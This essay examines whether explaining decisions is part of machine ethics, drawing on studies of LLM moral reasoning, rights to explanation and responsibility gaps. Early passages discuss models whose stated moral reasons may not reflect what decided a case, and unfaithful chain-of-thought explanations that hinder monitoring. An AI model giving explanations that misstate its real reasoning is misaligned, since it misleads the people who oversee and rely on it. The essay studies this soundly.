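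*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked at moral explanations alone. The researchers gave six dilemmas to 13 models and classified more than 600 responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through following society's rules, to universal ethical principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86 per cent of the models' responses, compared with about 20 per cent for people. The models also reasoned at nearly the same stage whatever the dilemma. The researchers suspect that training has taught models to sound morally mature, and call this "moral ventriloquism".

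They also compared the models' reasons with their choices. The two matched fairly well overall, but some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of a lower stage. This mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, not their choices. In his best-known dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife, and someone could defend either choice at any stage. Language models also did the classifying, and some of the paper's figures for the difference between models and people are inconsistent. The study shows that models use much the same elevated language for very different problems, so the language is a poor guide to what decided each case, but this does not prove that the stated reasons were false.

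Researchers have begun to ask for better tests. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and is competent if it produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. UAB, one co-author's university, gives allocating organ transplants as an example of a decision where this would matter. The paper argues that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when many people use it. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, similarly finds that existing tests give too much weight to correct verdicts and too little to the quality of the reasoning.

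The roadmap's definition makes acting for good reasons part of the goal, so a machine that acts on the right considerations is competent even if it cannot state them. Malle and Scheutz, by contrast, count communication as an element of moral competence. Under the roadmap's definition, explanation is one possible source of evidence about a machine's reasons, and not always the best one. Swapping the men and the women revealed more about GPT-5.2 than the model's explanation did. Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial tests, which try to make a model fail, with confirmatory ones. A supporter of the tool view could say that enough such tests would make explanations unnecessary for judging competence.

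For now, outsiders have little information about how faithful the newest models are, because no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), whose sources include OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, finds that OpenAI and Anthropic both report such tests but run and report them differently. Google DeepMind has published separate research on faithfulness but does not systematically report tests of it in its safety reports.

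### What belongs to the decision

LIME explains a robot's moral decision after the robot has made it, so the robot does not use the explanation to decide. Engineers could replace LIME with a rival method and get different weights for the same decision. The explanation may still help them repair the robot, and it may be accurate enough to give to a patient's family.

The argumentation graph is different because its arguments produce the decision, so when the robot reports them, it reports part of its own moral reasoning. But a robot could build the graph, answer the call and then erase the graph, and the patient would still receive the same care for the same reasons. The content of the explanation is therefore part of the decision, but giving the explanation is a separate act. Whether that act belongs to machine ethics still depends on whether morality includes answering to other people.

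A language model's chain of thought can be part of how it decides or only an addition to the decision. It is part of how the model decides if the model cannot solve the problem without writing out its reasoning, even if that reasoning is too condensed or disorderly to be a good explanation. If the model would choose the same lane or the same patient anyway, the reasoning is an addition, however sincere it sounds. This may often be the case with short moral dilemmas, since choosing between two lanes takes very little computation.

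Designers could reduce the uncertainty by having a language model write the arguments and a simple program calculate the decision from them alone. The arguments would then make a difference to every decision, as they do in the graph, and anyone could check this by removing one. But the model's selection of arguments might still depend on factors it doesn't state. If it left out every argument in favour of the patient at the end of the list, the decision would follow from the remaining arguments but still be biased against that patient.

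## The duty to explain and who bears it

When a care robot leaves a dying patient to fetch a doctor, telling the family why it left is a further act. If morality requires that act, then a machine that performs it is behaving well, and the explanation is more than a means to good behaviour. Speith's 2024 paper relies on this idea. The argument seems to be:

1. Morality sometimes requires that people receive an explanation of a decision that affects them.
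2. A machine behaves acceptably only if it does what morality requires in its situation.
3. Machine ethics aims to build machines that behave acceptably.
4. Therefore, explaining such decisions is part of what machine ethics aims at.

The first premise leaves open who must give the explanation and why morality requires one. If it is always a person who must give it, the conclusion does not follow. By the replacement test, explanation is only a tool if the duty to explain is like a surgeon's duty to wash her hands, which derives from her duty not to infect patients. It is a component if the duty is like her duty to mention the risks of an operation, since hearing them is part of giving informed consent. It would also be a component if the duty derived from no other duty or interest.

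### An interest in speaking for oneself

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a statistical model to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and its makers kept the details secret, so teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) compares such cases with that of Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and finally execute without telling him the charge.

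Vredenburgh understands a right as a limit on decision-makers' discretion. The limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose burdens light enough that nobody could reasonably reject it. The interest she has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", which is people's ability to put their interests and values to those who make the rules, to plan their lives around the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. She thinks unavoidable institutions in which some people have authority over others are fair and legitimate only if people have these abilities. Her argument doesn't depend on algorithms, since an office of clerks can be just as opaque.

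One objection is that people need only evidence that something has gone wrong. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. After a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test, his father complained to the American agency that handles workplace discrimination. No employer had explained anything, so evidence seems to have been enough. But Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would not have known that the test gave them grounds for complaint. To see this, they would have needed to know why the employers thought the test relevant to the job.

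Vredenburgh has fairly general explanations in mind. They cover the relevant rules and the main reasons for them, or what generally leads to the outcome people want. They usually leave out the motivating reasons behind a particular decision. For example, an Australian program looked for welfare fraud by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. It therefore sent mistaken debt notices to many people with seasonal work, who had earned nothing in some fortnights and a lot in others. Once campaigners had publicized the method, people could correct these mistakes without learning how the program had handled their own case. Vredenburgh also allows an institution to make decisions with a complicated program and explain them with simpler rules that approximately describe how the program works.

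She derives the duty to explain from self-advocacy, which she says explanations are necessary to protect. To apply the replacement test, suppose an infallible ombudsman reverses every mistaken or unfair decision and tells all applicants what they must do to succeed next time. Nobody would need an explanation to appeal or to plan, but people might still lack an informed say in the rules. In 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission asked the American public whether to repeal its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, people who did not know what the rules were for could not give a meaningful answer. Understanding the reasons for a rule seems to be part of having an informed say in it, as hearing the risks is part of informed consent.

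This helps Speith's argument less than it might seem. The part of self-advocacy that passes the test concerns making general rules, and the people who propose the rules can explain them. Explaining why a machine turned down a particular applicant mainly helps the applicant plan and appeal, and the ombudsman could replace the explanation for those purposes. Vredenburgh even thinks institutions should sometimes reduce the need for explanations. For instance, if there are very few routes to a good job, adding routes may help people more than detailed advice on how to get through the existing ones.

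### Reasons that people share

Brand and Nannini require the parties to a moral duty to be able to change places and to share their reasons with each other. A bank employee can share reasons with a loan applicant only if she has reasons of her own. On their view, someone acts as an agent only when she knows and adopts the reasons for what she does. An employee might approve a loan because the applicant's income is high enough for his debts and because she lends only to people who can repay. If she simply endorses an opaque program's recommendation, they say, she becomes the program's instrument. An explanation lets her compare the reasons for the recommendation with her own principles and then adopt or reject those reasons.

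On this account, sharing reasons passes the replacement test because it is part of how people with duties to each other relate, but explaining the program does not pass. Suppose the employee reads the application herself, reaches the same verdict as the program for good reasons, and gives those reasons to the applicant. The applicant then has everything that reciprocity requires, although nobody has explained the program. In a separate piece for Télécom Paris, Brand accordingly calls explainable AI an "instrumental means" of keeping meaningful human control.

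In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) similarly argues that people must be able to explain the decision, not the machine. If designers give an opaque program a suitable role, the people it supports can explain their decisions without referring to it. He would avoid systems that largely take over the decision and leave people to check the output.

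This solution has a weakness. An employee about to approve a loan might see that the program has given the applicant a low score, and then find something in the file that would justify a refusal. She can explain the refusal without mentioning the program, but she would have approved the loan if she hadn't seen the score. Her explanation is then no more faithful than that of a robot with a separate program for finding respectable reasons. To be sure that her stated reasons are her real ones, she may have to decide before she looks at the score. If the score then changes her mind, she needs to know why the program gave it.

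### Warranted trust and control

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, proposes a prima facie duty to make algorithms explicable when people use them in morally significant situations. A prima facie duty is binding unless another moral consideration outweighs it. For example, a hospital might justifiably choose a more accurate diagnostic program that nobody can explain, and an emergency service might have no time for explanations. A full explanation of a hiring decision could also reveal sensitive facts about the applicant.

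The duty to explain serves a different purpose for each of two groups. People who make decisions with an algorithm's help need explanations to protect their autonomy, so that they can judge whether to follow its advice. People affected by the decisions need explanations so that their trust is warranted. Robbins would direct explanations mainly to the first group because he thinks the only purpose of explanations is control. Cheon replies that an applicant may need an explanation even if she would also need some knowledge of banking to judge it.

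Cheon's account of trust draws on the philosophers Annette Baier and Karen Jones. People who merely rely on something are disappointed when it fails, but people who trust can also feel betrayed. A trustworthy person must be competent and must treat the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to act accordingly. A machine may be competent, but Cheon thinks it cannot respond to anyone's trust in this way. People who seem to trust a machine are therefore trusting a larger system that includes its designers, its operators and the institutions that test it.

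A prima facie duty is one that other duties can outweigh, and it may still be derived from a more general duty. The term might suggest otherwise because W. D. Ross, who made it famous, used it for duties such as keeping promises, which he did not derive in this way. Cheon, however, says that explicability is instrumental to autonomy and trustworthiness. His example of a pill works much like the replacement test. If a pill has proved safe and effective, and people know when to take it and when not to, nobody has to explain how it works. By the same reasoning, an opaque algorithm would need no explanation if people had good reason to trust it and could control how they used it.

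Cheon doubts that testing could achieve this where a fair process matters, because people cannot tell whether an opaque process is fair. According to Buijsman, however, Krishnan argued in 2020 that the distribution of a program's decisions is enough to reveal discrimination, and that developers can correct it without being able to explain the program. Such statistics can show that a bank refuses too many women, but they are much less useful to a woman who wants to know whether the bank misread her income. If better checks could catch those mistakes too, the duty to explain that Cheon describes would become less necessary.

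Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, also defend the right by appeal to trust, but they connect it with informed consent. They reject the view that consent is a single, complete transaction, especially when companies later put people's data to new uses. If consent has to continue for as long as a company uses the data, then people's understanding of that use may be part of their consent, which brings explanation closer to being a component of machine ethics. The argument applies best where consent matters. A court does not need a defendant's consent to use evidence against him, but it should still tell him the charge.

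### Explanation as respect

Most writers treat the value of explanations as instrumental. In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, for example, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) say that transparency has significant instrumental value because it can support autonomy, accountability and fairness. They define transparency as information sufficient for a certain audience and purpose, so its value depends largely on that purpose.

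Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, accepts that explanations are useful but argues that they are also valuable in themselves, because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanizing. In Korsgaard's terms, he claims that explanations have final value. He offers three independent arguments, from participation, knowledge and actualization.

The claim that opaque systems dehumanize people can be read in two ways. It may mean that these systems harm people by making them feel powerless or think of themselves as cases to process. If so, explanation is valuable because it prevents this harm, and anything else that prevented it would do as well. The claim may instead mean that deciding someone's fate without being ready to tell her why treats her as a thing, however she feels about it. Explanation would then be part of treating her as a person.

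Suppose a hospital's program moves a patient to a different ward every few days. Each move is in her interest, she is comfortable, and she isn't prone to worry. Nobody can tell her why she is being moved, and she never asks. The hospital moves its beds and scanners in the same way. If it is wrong to move a patient like this, it is wrong for some reason other than bad effects, and an explanation would be at least part of the remedy.

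Of the four accounts, this second reading gives explanation the best chance of passing the replacement test. It also gives the duty a different source, respect for persons. The duty would still derive from something more general, but as a part of respect and not as a means to it. Someone who cares only about results will deny that the patient is missing anything. Others may think that the hospital respects her enough if it answers whenever she asks, though it would still have to be able to explain its decisions.

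The argument does not apply to every machine. A cash machine that rejects an unreadable card without explanation annoys customers but hardly dehumanizes them. The charge of dehumanization is more plausible for decisions that involve a person's character, needs or prospects, which are the decisions Cheon has in mind.

### Doubts about a right to an explanation

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no such right. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that public decisions need reasons that citizens can accept, and a right to a general explanation of a whole automated system. They conclude that these rights are superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what matters. Edwards and Veale (2017) had already called a right to an explanation "probably not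 the remedy you are looking for" in the subtitle of *Slave to the algorithm?*.

A right to explanation would be unnecessary if other safeguards served the same purpose. For example, under a guideline of the American agency that received the complaint about Behm's rejections, a hiring procedure looks suspicious if one group's success rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. Regulators can apply this rule without explaining anything to applicants. Vredenburgh thinks that such statistics are often the best way to detect discrimination, and that they should trigger a demand for justification. But they will not reveal an isolated mistake, such as a form that one person forgot to sign. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people who made such mistakes received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them what was wrong.

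The charge of impossibility is more serious for systems that learn from data. According to *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, even the designers of such systems typically cannot understand how they operate. Still, a bank that cannot explain one program's decisions can use another program or let its staff decide. Vredenburgh holds that the right forbids an opaque procedure that imposes serious harms or denies people what they are entitled to, if they cannot learn how to comply with its rules. She is more lenient about the distribution of benefits, where simplified explanations may be enough. She acknowledges that a simplified explanation can create an illusion of understanding. An institution could technically satisfy the right by offering a few plausible rules that conceal how it really decides.

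Karlan and Kugelberg also see no good reason to demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar parts of social and natural science policy. For instance, a health ministry may plan vaccinations with a model that few citizens could understand. Vredenburgh can partly avoid this objection because the right she proposes covers human bureaucracies as well as algorithms. Accusing one person of fraud also differs from setting a schedule for everybody, because the accused has to defend herself and can't do so without knowing the basis for the accusation.

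Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation can secure an important good, such as catching an unjustified decision, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Even if they are correct, explainability could still be a component of machine ethics, since a duty can be genuine even if it seldom applies. Their concession is more damaging to that view because it treats explanation as a tool for catching errors. Colaner would have to reply that respect is among the goods in question and that explanation is part of respect in at least some decisions. No alternative could then secure that good better.

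### Where the duty falls

None of these philosophers places the duty on a machine. Vredenburgh places it on the decision-makers in powerful institutions. Cheon assigns it first to developers, because only they can directly make an algorithm explicable, but he also holds that organizations that adopt algorithms must demand explicability from developers, and that regulators must enforce it. Brand and Nannini place the duty on the employee who uses the program.

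The explanation people need sometimes makes it obvious who should give it. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, discusses a 2025 US policy under which the State Department used AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. In the first month and a half, 1,400 visas were reportedly revoked. Publishing the phrases that the program treats as suspicious would not explain why the department considers them good grounds for revoking a visa. Pamuk thinks governments owe the public a justification of the whole system, including the moral and political choices people made in designing and deploying it. Gillis and Simons, in *Explanation < Justification*, similarly argue that one should ask who has to justify what to whom before choosing a suitable form of explanation.

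Pamuk also warns against explaining only what people would have to change to get a different result. Suppose parents learn from a child-protection program that they could keep their child if they moved house. They know how to get what they want, but they cannot check whether the advice makes sense, and they can hardly ignore it. The explanation gives them some control over the outcome but also gives the state more control over their lives. If they learned why the authorities consider the house relevant, they could dispute that reasoning. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) likewise hold in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people who want to contest a decision need its rationale as well as information about the system.

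European law also places the duty on organizations. In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could require the party responsible for processing her data to explain the procedure and principles it had "actually applied", which seems a stricter standard than Vredenburgh's approximate rules. The court said a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be, though Pamuk distrusts explanations of that kind.

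Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. People seriously affected by the decision can ask the organization what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* places Article 86 under the heading of human intervention or oversight. The article was originally due to take effect in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments have since moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the article may have little practical effect before then.

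On both the legal and the philosophical accounts, the duty to explain belongs to people or their organizations, though the law could have placed its duties elsewhere and a legal duty does not prove a moral one. The duty therefore seems to be a matter for the ethics of AI in general and not for machine ethics.

### The machine as clerk

When a hospital clerk tells a family what happened, he discharges the hospital's duty to explain. Perhaps a machine can do the same. Vredenburgh wants institutions to provide free experts who explain their rules, and she suggests that AI systems could do this work where the stakes of each decision are lower.

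However, an act is not part of machine ethics just because it fulfills somebody's duty. The hospital could also fulfill its duty by sending a letter, and a letter has no ethics. Unlike the letter, the clerk has moral duties of his own, so he does wrong if he lies to the family, even on the hospital's orders. He also has to choose what to tell them and how to answer their questions. A machine may have no duties, but some machines have to make such choices and can make them well or badly.

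A defender of the component view can also point out that people bear the responsibility for everything else in machine ethics. If machines have no duties, a care robot has no duty to avoid running into patients, but the hospital and the manufacturer have a duty to ensure that it doesn't. Yet how the robot moves around patients is a standard topic in machine ethics. So the fact that people bear the duty to explain does not by itself exclude explanation from the field.

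The hospital can keep its robot from running into patients only through the robot's behaviour, but it can fulfil its duty to explain through a director, an engineer or a clerk, as long as one of them can find out why the robot acted as it did. Explaining becomes part of the robot's own conduct when the hospital gives it that job, or when nobody else is there to do it. Suppose a patient asks a robot at three in the morning why it will not give her another painkiller. If it ignores the question or invents an answer, it treats her badly, much as a night nurse would by doing the same. It treats her better by telling her that the next dose is not safe until five.

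This supports a limited version of the component view. Explaining is part of machine ethics, in the broad sense, when a machine's role includes dealing with the people its decisions affect. This doesn't mean that every ethical machine must be able to explain itself. A program that sorts X-rays overnight doesn't interact with patients, and a doctor can answer for its results. Even at the bedside, one system could set the dose and a separate robot could explain it, provided the robot has accurate information about that system.

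A good hospital clerk can tell a family that the sickest patients get priority, but if they ask what justifies this policy, he may have to refer them to the board that adopted it. A machine that applies a rule chosen by people is in the same position. It can repeat their reasons, but it cannot defend the rule on its own authority or agree to change it.

If an explanation is a form of respect, it may also matter who gives it. A hospital that lets a machine tell a family why their father went untreated may give them all the relevant facts and still seem to be avoiding them. If so, Colaner's argument, which is the strongest for counting explanation as a component of morality, also gives people a reason not to leave the explaining to machines. Who explains hardly matters for a question about a painkiller, and most patients would probably prefer an immediate answer from a robot to a nurse's answer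 an hour later. After a death, the family could reasonably insist on hearing from the director, even if the robot would tell them the same thing.

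## Responsibility for what a machine does

A family that insists on hearing from the hospital's director may want someone to take responsibility for their father's death, as well as information about it. Attributing responsibility is also one of the two moral concerns behind the claim in Speith's thesis that explainability is part of machine ethics. But holding someone responsible can mean tracing a fault to her, blaming her, making her pay compensation or asking her to account for what she did. Explanation may be replaceable for some of these purposes but not others.

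### The responsibility gap

People usually hold the operator of a machine responsible for harm it does while working as intended, and the manufacturer for harm caused by a defect. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the example of a candle, whose owner is responsible if he burns down his house while using it normally, but whose manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. Knowing how a machine will behave gives the operator control over it, and he accepts responsibility by using it.

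The rule relies on two necessary conditions of responsibility that go back to Aristotle. The control condition is that the action originates in the person and nobody forces her to do it. The knowledge condition is that she knows what she is doing, or is at least in a position to know. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, points out that Aristotle's list of things a person may be ignorant of includes the instrument she is using. Philosophers often overlook this item, but it matters when someone acts on the advice of a program she does not understand.

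Matthias argues that when a machine learns while it operates, there may be nobody who meets these conditions. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, along with estimates of how difficult the crossing was, and uses them to choose its route. The vehicle drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was suitable and free of mistakes, and that the vehicle relied on data it collected after landing. It would be unjust to blame either of them, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

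The gap can arise even if everyone has been careful. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to improve, so its makers have to allow them. In another of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average waiting time will approach the shortest possible, but that proof does not let anyone predict or prevent that particular delay.

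Accidents that are nobody's fault are not new. If a technician steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, and it falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, society bears the loss, as it does with other such accidents through taxes and insurance. Matthias worries because learning machines are spreading to places where people will not accept society bearing the loss with nobody to blame. He imagines a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping and then runs into a small child.

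Opacity makes the gap worse. Matthias notes that engineers can read and correct the rules in an expert system, but can only infer from a neural network's behavior what it has learned. An explanation can make someone responsible for a decision only if she receives it while she can still change the decision, so explaining the network after an accident cannot close the gap. If engineers discover that the Mars vehicle mistook the hole for a patch of dark sand, they understand the loss better, but this knowledge comes too late to prevent it.

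### Herbert and April

Speith and three other philosophers develop this idea in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022), using an example about hiring. A human resources manager, Herbert, rejects a Black woman, April, for a management job because of her race and sex. Herbert is responsible, and April can rightly blame him. Suppose instead that the company uses a fully automated system, which ranks her last for the same reasons. April has suffered the same discrimination, but no person has rejected her.

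Baum and colleagues give two reasons for wanting somebody to be responsible in such cases. People who expect to be blamed for bad decisions are likely to take more care over them. It also seems just that April should be able to demand an apology and amends from someone. Baum and colleagues compare her with Berta, who was harmed by a natural disaster and has nobody to blame, whereas many people helped set up the system that harmed April. This contrast may rest partly on a suspicion that one of those people was careless. If they had all taken every reasonable precaution, April's position would be closer to Berta's.

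The obvious people to blame are the developers or the managers who bought the system. They could be indirectly responsible for the outcome because of an earlier fault of their own, such as inadequate testing. Baum and colleagues think they often can't be held responsible in this way. So many people contribute to a system that it may be impossible to say whose fault an outcome is (the problem of many hands). The developers may also have been unable to foresee the bias, since they often lack data on characteristics such as applicants' sexual orientation. And the system may be the least biased one anybody could build, in which case they did nothing wrong by building it.

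Baum and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a "human in the loop", so that the system only makes recommendations and Herbert decides. They allow exceptions, since a film recommendation is too trivial to justify the effort, and a self-driving car may not have time to explain the situation to a person and hand over control. If such cars are much safer than human drivers, it may be right to accept the gap in responsibility.

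But having Herbert decide is not enough if he doesn't know why the system recommends rejecting April. Suppose a trustworthy organization has accredited the system, so he reasonably believes it is unbiased and follows the recommendation. Baum and colleagues explain why he is not to blame for the discrimination by using the idea that one action can have several descriptions. A woman who flips a switch and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes her neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for electrocuting him. Similarly, Herbert is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, because he was not in a position to know he was doing so.

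Herbert can know that April's race and sex lowered her score if an explanation shows this. If it shows instead that the system relied on her university, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the university is historically Black and that most people in her neighbourhood are Black, and check how the system rates otherwise similar candidates. He may still be unsure, but he has good grounds for suspicion, and April can blame him if he ignores them.

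This works because Herbert was already good at hiring before the company bought the system. One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples, meant for places without an experienced pathologist. An explanation that referred to cell shapes would help a pathologist judge the diagnosis, but not a nurse in a remote clinic. Matthias remarks that nobody would need such machines if an expert could check every one of them.

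The explanation may also be unfaithful. Baum and colleagues admit that a complex system's real reasons may be inaccessible, and suggest approximating the system with a simpler model, as LIME does. If the simpler model attributed April's low score to a lack of experience when the real cause was her race, Herbert would be less likely to discover the discrimination than if he had received no explanation, and he would have a good excuse for missing it.

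### When Herbert and the system disagree

In a longer version of the case, Herbert reads the ten leading applications himself and puts April in the top three. She has more relevant experience than most of the others, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and work experience abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased or have a bug, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs.

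Without an explanation, Herbert cannot tell which it is. Baum and colleagues conclude that his decision will be arbitrary whether he keeps April or drops her. Even if he wanted to harm the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he would not know which choice would do it. They present this as a dilemma for anyone who wants a person to decide with the help of an unexplained system. If the person and the system agree, or the person has conclusive reasons, the recommendation is pointless. If they disagree and the person's reasons are not conclusive, the person lacks the knowledge needed to be responsible.

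The claim that agreement makes the system pointless seems too strong. A doctor can be more confident in her diagnosis when a second opinion matches it. Even an unexplained disagreement can be useful, because it may prompt Herbert to reread April's application and find something he had missed. A smoke alarm is useful in the same way, although it doesn't show where the smoke is coming from.

The other half of the dilemma is more convincing, but it also has a weakness. The woman at the light switch had no reason to expect harm, whereas Herbert knows that systems like this one can have hidden biases. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend doesn't know whether a car is coming, but he is responsible if he hits one because he knew he was taking a risk. Perhaps Herbert is likewise responsible for risking discrimination. After all, an explanation that mentions only April's university and postcode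 just strengthens his suspicion.

Baum and colleagues could reply that the driver can wait until the road is clear, while Herbert has to choose and takes a risk either way. This is a fair defence of Herbert, but it suggests that the managers who made him work with an unexplained system are responsible for putting him in that position. They could have foreseen that he would sometimes have to guess, even if they could not have foreseen the mistake about April.

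Herbert could also avoid guessing by following whichever of them has been right more often. Baum and colleagues accept this where it is possible, but the two may have equally good records. It is also hard to know how often anyone has picked the best applicant, because the company never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done.

To settle the disagreement, Herbert needs to know the system's motivating reasons and how it used them. The disagreement may be about the facts. If the system rejected April for having too little experience, Herbert can check her application again. It may instead be about the significance of facts they agree on. Suppose both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system gives the Yale degree no weight because of the bribe, and also treats the bribe as evidence that April lacks integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples,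 agrees that the degree no longer counts, but he thinks April's rich, well-connected family would make her an asset to the company.

Herbert would learn from a counterfactual explanation that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. He could not tell from this whether the bribe counted against her or only cancelled the degree, and he accepts one of these judgements but not the other. Baum and colleagues therefore prefer an explanation that lists the most important reasons, how strong each one is and which facts cancel or weaken others. With this explanation, Herbert may come to accept how the system treats bribery, or he may keep April because her family has money. The explanation makes him responsible for his decision, though it doesn't guarantee a good one.

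But Herbert could get the knowledge that makes him blameworthy without an explanation. Suppose an inspector who is never wrong warns him that rejecting April would be an injustice, without telling him how the system ranked her. If he rejects her anyway, he is to blame. Similarly, a cook who serves mushrooms after an expert has told her they are poisonous cannot defend herself by saying she did not know which toxin they contained. By the replacement test, explanation is therefore a tool for making someone blameworthy. It may well be the best tool available, since no such inspector exists.

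### Finding the fault and paying for it

If a care robot gives a patient twice the correct dose of a painkiller, an explanation of why it did so can help people trace the mistake to a sensor, the code or the robot's moral rules, and then to those who may be responsible.

The fault may also be in the data. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a program that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma had died less often in the records it learned from, because hospitals monitored them more closely. A robot that used these predictions to decide whom to treat first would neglect patients in serious danger, even if its code and sensors worked perfectly.

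Responsibility for real accidents is usually harder to trace. Coeckelbergh adds a problem of "many things" to the problem of many hands. A faulty sensor may have contributed to the crash of Lion Air flight 610 through its interaction with the aircraft's software. Investigators of such a crash have to find out who made and maintained the sensor and who designed its connection to the software. The software may have passed through several companies over many years, and somebody may have adapted it for a purpose its first developers never considered. If nobody kept records of these changes, investigators cannot tell who was at fault even from a perfect explanation of the program's last output.

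Finding the technical fault does not settle who is to blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and its software seems to have classified her as a false alarm. Knowing this helps engineers correct the software, but somebody still has to judge whether Uber should have been testing the car on public roads, whether the state should have allowed it, and whether the person behind the wheel was paying enough attention.

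Other methods, such as the event logs already discussed, can replace explanation for this purpose. Engineers could even swap the care robot's parts one at a time until it gave the right dose. They would then know which part was faulty, and the hospital would know which supplier to complain to, even if nobody understood how the part had failed.

Under strict liability, the law can also make a person pay for certain kinds of damage even if she was not to blame. Baum and colleagues mention rules that make the registered keeper of a car liable for the damage it causes, and note that critics of Germany's law on automated driving wanted manufacturers to pay instead of owners. An injured pedestrian would have to show that the car hit her, but not why it did. If the only aim is to compensate her, explanation is a tool that is often unnecessary.

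### Responsibility to someone

Most discussions of responsibility for AI concern what the person using it has to know. Coeckelbergh adds that this person is responsible *to* the people affected by a decision as well as *for* the decision itself, and that they can reasonably ask her why she made it. He calls them "responsibility patients". This kind of responsibility is answerability, and others can ask on behalf of those who cannot ask for themselves.

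He gives the example of a judge who uses a program that recommends keeping someone in prison for longer, but who cannot explain the recommendation. She fails to meet the knowledge condition, because she doesn't properly know what she is doing. She also wrongs the prisoner, who is entitled to an answer. If her ignorance were the only problem, the prisoner would have no special claim to the explanation. She could read it, satisfy herself that the recommendation was sound and never share it with the prisoner.

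Answerability also applies in some cases where nobody deserves blame. When a patient dies on the operating table through nobody's fault, the surgeon still owes the family an explanation. The makers of the robot pet might also be blameless, but the injured child's parents could still expect them to find out why it was galloping around the flat. So someone may be answerable for what a machine did even if a responsibility gap means that nobody is to blame.

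Baum and colleagues think an answer would not be enough for April, who should also be able to resent the person who wronged her and call for sanctions. They may be right, but the answer is no less important, because she could hardly know whether to resent Herbert until she had heard his reasons. The system's explanation also helps Herbert answer her, because he can then say which considerations he accepted and why.

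To apply the replacement test, suppose the company corrects its system, disciplines the people at fault and pays April everything she would have earned, but nobody tells her why she was turned down. She has every result she could have hoped for from an explanation. She could still reasonably complain that the company has paid her without answering her, but if answerability mattered only for its results, she would have nothing left to complain about.

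Baum and colleagues suggest that leaving a responsibility gap open may sometimes be justifiable if the people affected receive compensation for having nobody to hold responsible. This fits the component view well, since people need compensation only for something they have lost. Awarding money for a loss, as courts do when someone loses a leg, does not imply that the thing lost was only a means of getting money.

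Being answerable means having to give reasons, so by definition nothing else can replace them. The substantive question is whether complete responsibility has to include answerability. Someone who values only good results might say that April wants an answer because silence makes her suspect that the company is hiding something, and that her wish would fade if she knew it was not. That is probably true of some people. But relatives of people who died in disasters often keep asking for an account long after they have received compensation and the authorities have changed the rules, and it would be strange to tell them that they already have everything responsibility requires.

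### Explanations that misdirect blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that after-the-fact explanations may also make it harder to hold the right people responsible. When people blame someone, they respond partly to that person's reasons for acting. A system that gives reasons for its decisions can therefore look like something that acts intentionally and deserves blame. It also looks competent, and people tend to blame those who seem capable of having prevented the harm. The more they blame the system, the less attention they may pay to its developers.

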